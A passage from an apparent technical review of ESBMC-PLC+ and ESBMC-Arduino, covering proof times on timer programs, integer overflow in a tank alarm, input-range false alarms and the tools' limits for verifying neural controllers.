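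The choice of prover also matters most for programs with timers. The next table compares ESBMC-PLC+ with the two nuXmv algorithms that PLCverif can use for proofs over all cycles. The programs are safe and the times are in seconds.

| Program | Timer variables | ESBMC-PLC+ | nuXmv (BDDs) | nuXmv (IC3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Bottle filling | 2 | 0.04 | 86 | 102 |
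| Elevator | 2 | 0.19 | 86 | 107 |
| Traffic light | 8 | 0.19 | over 120 | over 120 |

One of the paper's examples contains a mistake in the specification. The program starts motor A, waits for a timer, then stops A and starts motor B. The tool proved that the motors never run together. It also found a state in which B runs without A, which Dantas and colleagues call a real safety defect. But forbidding that state as well would prevent B from ever running, and the program is meant to run B after A stops.

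### A model of the board

*ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) models the sensors and processors of particular small open-hardware boards, which ESBMC-PLC+ does not do. A short description of each board gives its integer size and the resolution of its analogue inputs and outputs. The tool recognises analogue inputs by their addresses in the PLC program, so the engineer does not have to enter their ranges.

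The main example is a tank alarm that should sound at 80 per cent. The sensor reading lies between 0 and 1,023, and the program multiplies it by 100 when converting it to a percentage. On an Arduino Uno, integers have 16 bits and cannot exceed 32,767. A reading of 898, or 88 per cent, gives 89,800, which wraps around to 24,264, so the program computes 23 per cent. The alarm can never sound on this board, because even the largest 16-bit integer corresponds to only 32 per cent. With 32-bit integers, the tool proves the same program correct.

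The input ranges matter as much as the integer size. Without them, ESBMC reported overflows in 54 of 123 real PLC programs. All were false alarms that required impossible readings, such as −32,764 from a sensor that cannot go below zero. Adding the ranges removed the false alarms, but ESBMC then classified those 54 programs as "unknown" rather than "safe". In total, it proved 32 programs free of overflow and left 91 undecided. These proofs assume that every integer input is a reading between 0 and 1,023, so they would not cover an input that receives larger numbers over a network connection.

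Neither paper tests a neural controller, and no one appears to have published a trial of either tool on one. The 18 benchmarks for ESBMC-PLC+ are programs for tanks, lifts, traffic lights and similar equipment. The 123 programs for ESBMC-Arduino consist mostly of on-off logic and timers.

The cooling tower network would be a natural first test, but its code is written in the Siemens dialect, which ESBMC-PLC+ does not accept. The tool supports decimal numbers and arrays in textual programs, so it could in principle read a translated version. The 750 unanswered tasks in the floating-point experiment suggest that the proof would still be difficult.

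ESBMC-Arduino replaces any block that uses floating-point arithmetic with an arbitrary output in its declared range. For a neural controller, this would mean treating the network's output as any value in that range. Dantas and colleagues' method could still prove that a limit on the fan speed works, because the limit holds whatever the network computes, but it could not prove that the network keeps the water cool. Controllers made of lookup tables might suit both tools better, since these controllers use only bits in their internal calculations.
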